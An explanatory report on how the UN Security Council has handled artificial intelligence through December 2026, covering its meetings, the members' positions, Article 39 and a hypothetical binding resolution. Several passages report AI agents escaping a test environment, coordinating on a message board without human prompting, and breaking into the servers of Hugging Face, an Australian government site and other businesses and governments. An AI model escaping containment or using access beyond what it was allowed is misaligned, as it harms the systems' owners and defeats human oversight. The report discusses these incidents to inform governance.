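As of early December 2026, the Security Council had made no Article 39 determination about AI and had not ordered any state to limit the technology. It had heard many warnings, including one from the head of a leading AI company, who said that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk. But its only known text devoted to technology, a 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments in general, placed no duties on governments. The permanent members disagree about what the Council should do. Russia doubts that AI as a general subject falls within the Council's mandate, and the United States opposes global regulation.

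### The meetings

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and members have returned to the subject every year since.

| Date | Type of meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal briefing, called by Britain | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| December 2023 | Informal, hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation |
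| 19 December 2024 | Formal briefing, called by the United States | AI and international peace and security |
| 4 April 2025 | Informal, hosted by Greece, France and South Korea | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Formal open debate, called by South Korea | AI and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts |
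| 23 September 2026 | Formal meeting, called by France | AI and international security |
| 24 November 2026 | Formal open debate, called by Latvia | Technological change and conflict resolution |

The meetings of December 2023 and April 2025 followed the "Arria formula", which lets any member host a discussion outside the Council's formal proceedings. These meetings cannot adopt Council texts. Nearly two-thirds of the 23 meetings on technology that members held between 2016 and 2025 took this form, partly because the subject is politically sensitive, according to Security Council Report.

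The Council has no standing agenda item on technology, so a meeting on the subject depends on a member that wants one. This is often the state holding the presidency, which changes every month. Members have discussed AI under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security".

At these meetings, invited experts and UN officials give their assessments, and ambassadors and ministers state their governments' positions. The Council acts only when it adopts a resolution or agrees on a statement. Headlines can make a speaker's view look like a Council decision. The title of the UN press release *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* comes close to the wording of Article 39, but the release reports a warning by a UN counter-terrorism official, Alexandre Zouev.

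### Warnings from invited speakers

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, briefed the Council in September 2025 and September 2026. In 2025 he said that some AI systems might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years if recent trends continued. He was worried about a few companies or countries gaining too much power, malicious use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and humans permanently losing control of AI. He asked governments to plan for these possibilities "even if their probability is small", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

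Bengio sounded more alarmed a year later. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and he was helping to lead the UN's new scientific panel on AI. A few days before he addressed the Council, the panel had concluded that the incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably keep such systems under control, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Bengio told the Council on 23 September that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that it faced "an unprecedented threat", as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. A briefer's words have no legal effect, though lawyers would be arguing about whether the same words in a Council resolution were an Article 39 determination.

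Three company leaders spoke after him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the main risks were misuse of AI models and loss of control over them, and that both were serious enough to concern the Security Council. He said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists his three suggestions:

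- narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons;
- methods of evaluating AI that keep pace with its development;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

The first suggestion would add less than it appears to, because Resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit private groups from making biological weapons, with or without AI, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make them. Common testing standards would be a bigger change, because no Council resolution requires states to test AI models.

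Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned about loss of control and about a person, company or country using the most powerful models to impose its views on others. He said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and asked for standards on risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, disagreed with the emphasis on powerful AI. He thought the biggest risk was its unequal distribution, which could favour attackers over defenders and leave a handful of companies and countries far ahead of the rest. He also criticised "fear-based narratives". His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument, since Hugging Face distributes openly available models, but his company's experience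 shows that restrictions on AI can hinder defenders too.

Secretary-General António Guterres has also pressed the Council to act. In November 2026 he said it had a special duty to ensure that competition over new technologies did not destabilise international peace and security, according to the Iranian news site Javan Online. He spoke at a debate that Latvia had already called and did not make a formal referral under Article 99.

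### The positions of the permanent members

| Member | What its government has said |
|---|---|
| China | AI should not become a "runaway horse" (2023); countries need stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation (2026) |
| France | The world needs an international framework to regulate AI (2026) |
| Russia | It is unclear how AI as a general subject relates to the Council's mandate (2025) |
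| United Kingdom | Governments cannot leave the protection of the public to technology companies (2026) |
| United States | The Council should help countries share good practice and should not set up a global regulatory scheme (2026) |

The United States and Russia object to different things. The United States has been willing to discuss AI in the Council but rejects international control of it. At the 2023 meeting, it warned against using AI to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. Its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the December 2024 meeting, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council,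 "You cannot govern technology you do not understand."

That is a reasonable argument for building expertise before writing detailed rules, but a weaker one against having any international rules, because governments often have to regulate dangers that scientists only partly understand. The driftnet moratorium, for example, put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using driftnets.

In September 2025, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned what AI as an overarching theme had to do with the Council's work. Russia has not kept technology out of the Council altogether, and in 2014 it organised a debate on peacekeeping that covered the use of unarmed drones. It has a point about AI, since the term covers both translation software and systems that choose bombing targets, and most uses of it have nothing to do with war. The objection would be weaker against a resolution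 about one specific danger.

France and Britain want more regulation, but there are no reports of either asking the Council to impose it. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting on 23 September, compared AI to nuclear technology at the start of the atomic age and said the international community had to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

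China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported closer international cooperation and asked states to give equal importance to development and security. China's most important talks on AI may be with the United States, outside the Council. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington the day after the Council met, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control. An agreement between those two governments would cover most of the leading AI companies without a Council vote.

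### The elected members

Elected members have organised much of the Council's work on technology, but they want different things from the Council. Greece has been the most ambitious. Its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said in the 2025 debate that the Council "must rise to govern the age of AI", as it once rose to the challenge of nuclear weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, wanted the Council to promote human control over military AI and encourage good practice in peace operations, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

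Other members were more concerned about being left behind. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed. Many of these states would struggle to carry out a Council order to control AI, just as governments without the staff to run export controls struggled to carry out Resolution 1540.

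Latvia, which joined the Council in 2026, sees a narrower role for it. Its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this was the General Assembly's task, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. This division would reassure countries without a Council seat, but it would leave binding rules to a treaty, which each government could decline to join.

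The debate Latvia arranged on 24 November reflected this narrower view. It covered how technology could help with early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and postwar recovery, as well as its risks, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). So many states wanted to speak that it ran into a second day. India, which is not a Council member, said that terrorists' possible misuse of new technologies was "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, also non-members, asked for human control or oversight. Reports of the debate describe these speeches but no new Council text.

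Some members have tried to make progress with their own statements. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece said they would "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate. The Council uses "seized" for matters it keeps on its agenda, so the sentence reads like part of a resolution, but it committed only the four governments, and Slovenia left the Council that day. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, thinks the statement was useful because it avoided the argument over who should govern AI and left room for further discussion.

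### The presidential statement of October 2024

As of March 2026, the Council's only stand-alone text on technology was a presidential statement of 21 October 2024 (S/PRST/2024/6). Switzerland, then an elected member, drafted it. The statement addresses the effect of scientific developments on peace and security, a much broader subject than AI.

The Council recognised that advances in different scientific fields were combining in ways that could speed up technological progress, bringing both promise and risks for international peace and security. It affirmed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law and took note of the General Assembly's work. It stressed international cooperation and the need to narrow the scientific gap between countries, and committed to taking scientific advances into account more systematically.

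The Council's 2024 wording is milder than its wording on any of the three epidemics. In 2000 it said that HIV, if unchecked, might pose a risk to stability, whereas in 2024 it weighed risks against benefits and did not say that any particular technology endangered peace. The only new commitment was the Council's own, and it set no deadline or procedure for keeping it.

Switzerland and other members also wanted the Secretary-General to report on these developments, but did not succeed. Even the cautious 2011 statement on climate change had included such a request. Without regular reports, members depend on whichever experts that month's president invites.

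The statement still has some political value. Every member had to agree to it, so Russia, China and the United States all accepted that scientific change deserves the Council's attention when it affects peace. A government that now says technology is outside the Council's remit would have to explain why it agreed. But the American government has since changed and might not accept the same text today.

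### Why Estonia's draft on cyber threats failed

An earlier attempt at a presidential statement shows how hard it is for the Council to agree on a more specific text. In June 2021 Estonia, then an elected member, organised the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity. Afterwards it showed a draft statement to other members individually to see whether they would accept it.

The draft was cautious and created no new duties. According to Security Council Report, it apparently expressed concern about the malicious use of digital technology, encouraged cooperation and responsible behaviour, and noted that existing international law applied to what states did online. Most members supported its aims, but two disagreements remained, and Estonia dropped the idea.

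One was about the law. All five permanent members had accepted elsewhere in the UN that the Charter applies in cyberspace, but they disagreed about how. They differ, for example, on when a cyberattack is serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would allow the victim to use force in self-defence. Russia argues that applying existing law to digital technology "should not be automatic", because such technology crosses borders and makes attackers hard to identify. Even a general sentence about international law could therefore look like a concession.

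Members also feared that a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's work on the same subject. Russia had started that work in 1998 and regarded the Assembly as the main forum. The concern was plausible because a new Assembly working group on digital security had a mandate until 2025, though the draft acknowledged the Assembly's achievements. China and Pakistan had made a similar objection to the Council's first climate debate in 2007.

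Switzerland probably succeeded three years later because its subject was general. Its statement said that science must respect international law, but did not have to specify how the law treats a particular kind of attack, and it also mentioned the benefits of technology. A country proposing a statement on AI would face the same choice between wording vague enough for everyone to accept and wording from which governments would learn something new.

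### Why states that report cyberattacks rarely invoke Article 39

Governments often write to the Council about cyberattacks. Albania reported in September 2022 that it had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on its government systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Iran has complained about Stuxnet, a program that damaged its nuclear facilities, and blamed Israel and the United States. Russia has accused other states, mainly the United States, of more than 12 million attacks on its election commission's website. Few such letters cite Article 39, and most do not ask the Council to meet.

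The clearest of several likely reasons is that responsibility is hard to prove. An investigator may trace an attack to a particular computer without learning who ordered it, and governments usually want strong evidence before publicly accusing another state.

Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member can bring the Council a dispute or a situation that might cause international friction, without invoking Article 39. The Council then decides whether there is a threat to the peace. Staying within Chapter VI has a small legal advantage, because a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under that chapter, whereas an accused permanent member may veto decisions under Chapter VII. However, members have rarely applied the abstention rule.

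The veto makes a request for enforcement look futile when the accused state is a permanent member or a close ally of one. In early 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack on its government, courts and media. Members discussed it in private under "any other business". Britain, Estonia and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia rejected the accusation, and the Council adopted nothing.

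Governments with their own cyber forces may have another reason to be cautious. If they persuade the Council to call one cyber operation a threat to the peace, other states can use the same argument against their own operations.

The Council held a formal meeting in September 2024, after thousands of communication devices exploded in Lebanon. Lebanon described this as a cyber operation, and the deaths and injuries made it much harder to treat it as a technical matter. Russia, despite its usual reservations, joined the discussion and suggested that Lebanon use a UN directory of official contacts for cyber incidents. As of January 2026, 121 states had named a contact in the directory.

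Incidents caused by AI may be even harder to fit into this system. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. If an AI agent acts without instructions, there may be no hostile government to accuse. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* similarly argues that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them.

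The Council determined that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to the peace although nobody had started it deliberately. It could do the same for an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. The difficulty would be more practical than legal, because the Council would still have to decide which governments should act and what they should do.

### The informal expert group

By early November 2026, Latvia and Greece had created an Informal Expert Group on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first session that month. Security Council Report had recommended something similar in March, so that members could follow technology between the occasional high-level meetings and consider it in their work on particular countries.

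The Council can create subsidiary bodies, such as the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and give them tasks by resolution, but according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the permanent members do not agree enough to create one for AI. Two elected members can start an informal group without a resolution, so nobody can veto it, but the lack of a resolution also means the group has no authority over states. It can invite specialists, share information and suggest questions or wording to Council members, but it cannot order a government or company to hand over information, impose sanctions or make an Article 39 determination.

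The Council already has a model for this. Germany and other members set up an informal expert group on climate and security in 2020, and members could keep using it after Russia vetoed the climate resolution in 2021. Such a group can let members keep discussing a subject when the Council cannot agree on a text. But it depends on the members that run it, and Greece's term on the Council ends on 31 December 2026.

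The group is separate from a forum on military AI that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, launched in October 2026. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that all five permanent members had funded its new centre on AI and peace, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). Funding research commits the five governments to much less than a Council resolution would.

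### Whether the Council has designated AI a threat

No Council resolution or presidential statement is known to have determined that AI is a threat to the peace. The October 2024 statement did not, and no later meeting on AI is known to have produced a text that did. The NYU Center on International Cooperation wrote in September 2026 that the place of AI under Article 39 remained "underdeveloped", which suggests that the Council had not made such a determination.

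Resolution 2826 of 14 July 2026 concerns attacks on ships in the Red Sea by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, not AI, although the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026) lists it under the same general heading as the AI meetings. Its single operative paragraph extends the Secretary-General's reporting on those attacks by six months, as Arab News' *UN Security Council renews monitoring of Houthi Red Sea attacks* (2026) explains. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained.

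In its counter-terrorism resolutions, the Council treats terrorism as the threat and mentions new technologies as tools terrorists might use. Those findings would not cover an AI model that became dangerous without terrorist involvement.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's debates matter anyway, because repeated support for ideas such as "meaningful human control" helps to form customary international law. The speeches may well make it harder for a government to defend giving machines control over the use of force. But they are weak evidence of existing law, because many speakers were asking for new rules, as the Assembly did in its votes on autonomous weapons. State practice does not clearly support a rule requiring meaningful human control either, since armies already use AI to help select targets.

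## What a binding Council decision on advanced AI would require

The Security Council could lawfully order every state to control advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. The resolution would need nine votes and no veto. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, can each veto it. Governments would then have to write the order into their own laws, because the Council cannot regulate a company directly. No Council member is known to have proposed such a resolution.

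### A hypothetical resolution

The following hypothetical text borrows the structure and verbs of Resolution 1540 but is much shorter. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the resolution.

The Security Council could determine that developing and releasing advanced AI systems without effective safeguards constitutes a threat to international peace and security, and then decide, under Chapter VII of the Charter, what all States must do. The resolution could cover general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those that tests have shown can substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or can keep running outside their developer's control. States would have to refrain from supporting anyone who develops such a model without a licence. They would also have to adopt and enforce laws that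 prohibit anyone, including public bodies, from training or releasing one without a licence, and make each licence conditional on safety tests, protection against theft and the reporting of serious incidents. All States would report within six months to a committee of all Council members. These obligations and the committee would expire after three years unless the Council renewed them.

| Clause | Whom it would bind | Effect |
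|---|---|---|
| Determination | Nobody | Allows the Council to use its Chapter VII powers |
| 1. Definition | All states, when they apply the other clauses | Fixes which models the duties cover |
| 2. No support | All governments | Applies at once, without a new law |
| 3. Laws and licences | All governments; companies and public laboratories only through national law | Creates the actual controls |
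| 4. Committee | All governments, which must report | Lets the Council see what states have done |
| 5. Duration | Nobody | Ends the duties unless the Council votes to keep them |

The first dispute would probably be over the determination. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* says that governments agree AI poses some risks, but that their views of those risks differ greatly, particularly between developed and developing countries. The hypothetical text therefore describes a kind of conduct and does not call AI itself a threat. This partly addresses Russia's doubt that AI as a general subject belongs in the Council.

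The definition combines two kinds of test because neither works well alone. A regulator can check the planned amount of computation before training starts, and some laws already set a limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a Californian law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they needed a third as much each year as the year before, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028, below the Californian limit. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but it can't be done until the model exists.

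Governments would also have to test AI models in the same way. Otherwise one state might apply the resolution to a model that another exempted, much as national control lists differ under Resolution 1540. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems.

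Paragraph 2 is stricter than it looks. On the day the Council adopted the resolution, almost no developer would hold the kind of licence it describes, so governments would immediately have to stop funding or otherwise supporting nearly all developers. An actual resolution would need a transition period.

Paragraph 3 would have the largest effect. Every state would have to pass a law, including states with no AI industry, because otherwise a company could move its training there. The timing of the control matters more than it does for weapons materials. Nicolini points out in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that people can copy and transfer an AI model at minimal cost, unlike nuclear material or nerve agents. Once a company has published a model, border controls cannot stop it from spreading. Companies would therefore need the licence before release, which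 would most affect those that publish their models openly.

The reporting clause is stricter than the one in Resolution 1540, where the Council only "calls upon" states to report. Under "shall report", failing to report would breach the Charter. However, few countries have a company able to train a covered system, so most reports would contain little more than a copy of the new law. The most important reports would cover American and Chinese companies, and would go to a committee on which both governments sit. Council committees normally decide by consensus, so either government could block criticism of itself.

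If the resolution's duties had no end date, as in Resolution 1540, one permanent member could block their repeal, but if they expired after three years, one permanent member could end them by vetoing renewal. A fixed term makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, and it might persuade a reluctant government to abstain. But companies might also put off expensive changes in the hope that the rules would lapse.

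### Companies that break no law

The hypothetical text uses "anyone" where Resolution 1540 uses "non-State actor". "Non-State actor" excludes people and entities acting under a state's lawful authority, so a ban that used the term as Resolution 1540 defines it would not apply to a company that trains a model under a government licence.

It is less clear whether a company is a non-state actor if its country requires no licence. The more natural reading is that an ordinary registered business doing something its government permits is not one. On a stricter reading, obeying the law is different from having a state's authority, so every unlicensed AI company would be one. Neither reading gives a sensible basis for a worldwide rule, because a ban on non-state actors would have almost no effect on the main developers under the first and would stop nearly all private development under the second.

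Resolution 1540 was mainly a response to terrorists and smugglers. With advanced AI, many scientists worry more that a well-known, law-abiding company will build something it cannot control. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped and set up a message board to plan it, without human prompting. A criminal law cannot deter a program, so the duty has to fall on the people and companies that build or run it.

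The words "including public bodies" would be harder to get through the Council because they would cover military and intelligence laboratories, whereas Resolution 1540 did not require any government to give up its own weapons. The permanent members would probably delete the phrase. But without it, a company might avoid the licence by doing its riskiest work under a government contract.

### A threat that has not happened yet

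Under Article 39, the Council must find that a threat exists, but it need not wait for anyone to be harmed. In 2004 it acted before any private group was known to have a nuclear weapon, but nuclear weapons already existed and their effects were well known. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works to contain an existing threat, while the draft is meant to prevent one from ever existing. A Council finding about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would therefore rest on forecasts that experts disagree about.

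Governments that remember the Council's experience with Iraq will want good evidence before they accept another country's account of what a secret AI system can do. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council recognised a threat from Iraq's defiance of Council resolutions and from the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. After the American-led invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

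Waiting is also risky because, as Security Council Report notes, the dangers of a new technology may become apparent only after people have deployed it at scale, when they may be harder to contain. The organization recommends that the Council anticipate such dangers and not just react to them.

The best way around the problem is to base the finding on something already happening. By December 2026 there were many examples. Trager writes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent, among others, have discovered their agents breaking into computer systems, including those of outside businesses and governments. The Council could determine that building systems their makers cannot reliably contain is already a threat, without predicting when superintelligence will arrive. This finding would be a solid basis for duties to test and contain models, but a weaker one for a permanent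 ban on superintelligence research, which depends much more on the forecasts.

### What national courts would do

Even a clear Council decision might have no effect in a national court. The leading American case is *Diggs v. Richardson*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1976. Charles Diggs, a member of Congress, and others sued to stop American officials from dealing with South Africa over imports of seal furs from Namibia. They relied on Security Council Resolution 301 (1971), which followed the World Court's Namibia opinion and called upon states to avoid such dealings.

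Without deciding whether the resolution bound the United States, the judges held that it gave American citizens no rights a court could enforce unless Congress passed a law to carry it out. The Council had addressed the relevant paragraphs to governments and left it to them to act.

Paragraph 3 of the hypothetical resolution would fail this test even more clearly, because it requires states to pass laws. If Congress passed none, the United States would be in breach of the Charter, but an American company could go on training models without a licence and a court would not stop it.

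The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 allows the president, without further action by Congress, to carry out Council measures under Article 41 by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. This power would probably be enough to stop an American company from selling chips to an unlicensed laboratory abroad, but it is doubtful that it would support a licensing system for a company training a model in California.

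Congress can also pass a law that conflicts with a Council decision. In 1971 it allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, despite binding UN sanctions. Diggs sued over that too, and in 1972 the same court held that Congress could override the country's treaty obligations, regardless of other states' views.

Other legal systems make Council decisions easier to carry out, within limits. In Britain, the United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers carry out Article 41 measures by order, without a new act of Parliament. In 2010 the Supreme Court quashed such an order, which froze the assets of terrorism suspects under Resolution 1373, because ministers had gone further than the general words of the act allowed. Parliament had to pass emergency legislation. The Dutch constitution allows some decisions of international organisations to take direct effect, but only if their content can bind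 everyone. An instruction to write a law cannot bind everyone, so the Netherlands would need a statute as well.

### Other routes

| Route | What it needs | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's letter under Article 99 | The Secretary-General's own decision | Nobody |
| General Assembly declaration | A majority, or two-thirds if it concerns peace and security | Nobody |
| Uniting for Peace | Deadlock in the Security Council, then a two-thirds vote in the Assembly | Nobody |
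| Advisory opinion | A request from the Assembly or the Council | Nobody, but the duties it interprets may already bind states |
| Treaty | Negotiation and ratification | States that join |
| Council decision | Nine votes and no veto | All UN members |

The quickest route would be a letter from the Secretary-General under Article 99. The Council's rules of procedure require its president to call a meeting if the Secretary-General sends one. Guterres used the article over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire. A letter on AI would get governments' attention, but any resolution that followed would also be subject to veto. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will probably decide whether to send one.

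An Assembly declaration avoids the veto, but it would struggle to win a large majority. A draft on civilian AI governance split the Second Committee in November 2026 even though it imposed no duties. A declaration calling advanced AI a threat to peace would be more controversial, unless it dealt with a narrow danger that the main developers' governments already agreed on.

Uniting for Peace is a procedure the Assembly created in 1950. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and no state can veto the request. The Assembly held such a session on Ukraine in 2022. For AI, supporters would first have to put a draft resolution to the Council and have a permanent member veto it. The Assembly could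 then recommend, for example, that states refuse to supply chips to developers who do not test their models. Willing governments could act together on that recommendation, as they did on driftnets, but it would not bind the others.

An advisory opinion would address duties that states already have. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what governments must do to prevent companies on their territory from causing serious harm abroad with AI. American or Chinese opposition would not necessarily block the request, since the Assembly's 1994 request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43. The judges might apply a standard of care like the one in their climate opinion, which took almost 28 months from request to delivery. An opinion on AI might arrive in 2029 and call for reasonable care without specifying which tests or safeguards that requires.

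States could write much more detailed rules in a treaty, but any of them could refuse to join. Under the draft superintelligence agreement of 2025, parties would neither develop superintelligence nor allow it within their borders. To deal with states that refuse to join, the parties would deny them access to AI chips and the means of making them. This resembles the American import bans on fish and might work against a small country. It would work much less well if the United States stayed out, because American companies design most of the chips.

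The Global Governance Forum (2024) suggests making more use of Article 26 of the Charter, which covers the Council's non-binding plans for regulating armaments. Article 26 fits advanced AI poorly, because a model that writes software and answers medical questions is not obviously an armament.

### The case for binding rules

The widest appeal for binding rules, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, came in September 2025 from two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

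The organisers give examples of red lines but do not insist on any particular ones. States might prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission, systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose control of them, and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Under the organisers' plan, a treaty would set the rules, governments would license and audit developers, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance.

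The organisers' best argument for a binding text on AI red lines is that companies could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. If this is right, it favours a Council decision over a treaty, because a treaty leaves gaps if some states don't join. But the organisers do not propose a Council decision. They suggested that, by the end of 2026, either the Assembly could adopt a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing governments could start them. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such set of red lines.

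The campaign's history is too optimistic in listing the 2005 declaration on human cloning, which changed little, among the successes of international cooperation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a much better precedent. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But nobody can check what an AI model will do as simply as inspectors can count and weigh chemical weapons.

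In May 2025, an expert panel made a similar case in a report to the General Assembly. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents with no power over states, had convened the panel. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired it. Its nine members included Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese scholar of public policy.

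The panel was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It thought AGI could emerge within the decade, while national and international controls would take years to set up, so governments had to start before the danger had fully arrived. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) says the panel asked for a special Assembly session on AGI. According to the extracts in dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, that session would consider four steps:

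- an observatory to follow AGI research and give governments early warning;
- a system of international certification for secure and trustworthy AGI;
- a framework convention with tiers of risk, possible licensing, and red lines or "tripwires" on development;
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

Only the convention would clearly create binding duties, and only for states that joined it. The panel left most of the hard choices, including where to set the red lines, to the convention's negotiators. A year later, The Millennium Project (2026) warned in a presentation that an AI able to improve itself could be two to five years away, and that without regulation people might be unable to turn it off.

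The proposals of 2026 range from an outright ban to a much looser framework. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that states should prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning. At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He did not say in that appeal whether the framework should be binding, though he has explicitly asked for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

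Nicolini proposes that the Security Council either amend Resolution 1540 to cover AI or adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini is mainly concerned with AI-enabled weapons, such as the autonomous drones reported in Libya, and does not claim that AI is equivalent to a weapon of mass destruction.

A separate resolution would be safer than amending Resolution 1540, because reopening 1540 would let governments renegotiate duties they have already accepted, and because 1540 already covers part of the problem. Its definition of "means of delivery" includes unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not AI steers them. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology, so a government could put an AI model for designing pathogens on its national control list today. A general-purpose model is harder to fit into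 that text, because its developers did not build it for weapons and most people use it for other purposes.

### The case for advisory standards

The Council can pass binding rules within months, but changing them is harder. Resolution 1540 took about seven months to negotiate, and Chatham House noted in 2004 that resolutions like it create law much faster than treaties do. Supporters of advisory standards argue that binding rules would be too slow, and the Stimson Center observed after the Council's 2025 debate that diplomats designed many UN processes in an era of telegrams. The objection is stronger for updates, since each one needs nine votes and no veto. A committee of engineers could revise a test for dangerous capabilities much faster than the Council could amend a resolution.

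The Council would also need technical expertise, because its members are diplomats and few of their governments could judge whether a particular safeguard works. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended an exchange where standards organisations, companies and scientists could work out common standards. It did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage, but thought states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious. After the incidents of 2026, that condition is much closer to being met.

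The Council's lack of technical expertise is a good reason to leave technical details out of a resolution, but it does little to justify omitting a binding duty, because the Council does not need to know how to test an AI model to require that someone competent test it.

Governments have used the sovereignty argument in opposite ways. In the 2025 debate, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted by the Stimson Center. President Donald Trump instead gathered company leaders in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. CNews reports that China's ambassador replied to the American position in the Council by accusing some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. Many other states worry that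 a few powerful governments will write rules for everyone else, a concern also raised in the debate on Resolution 1540.

The veto is the most serious obstacle. At least for now, Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because the United States and China each seem to believe they must outpace the other. He proposes a new international body to set standards for AI, modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

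Finance offers an encouraging example of how such standards can work. The intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force publishes non-binding recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. It also lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there and gives governments a strong reason to comply. In Resolution 1617 (2005), the Security Council "strongly urges" all states to follow the Task Force's recommendations. Resolution 1373 legally requires states to criminalise terrorist financing, and experts keep the detailed standards up to date.

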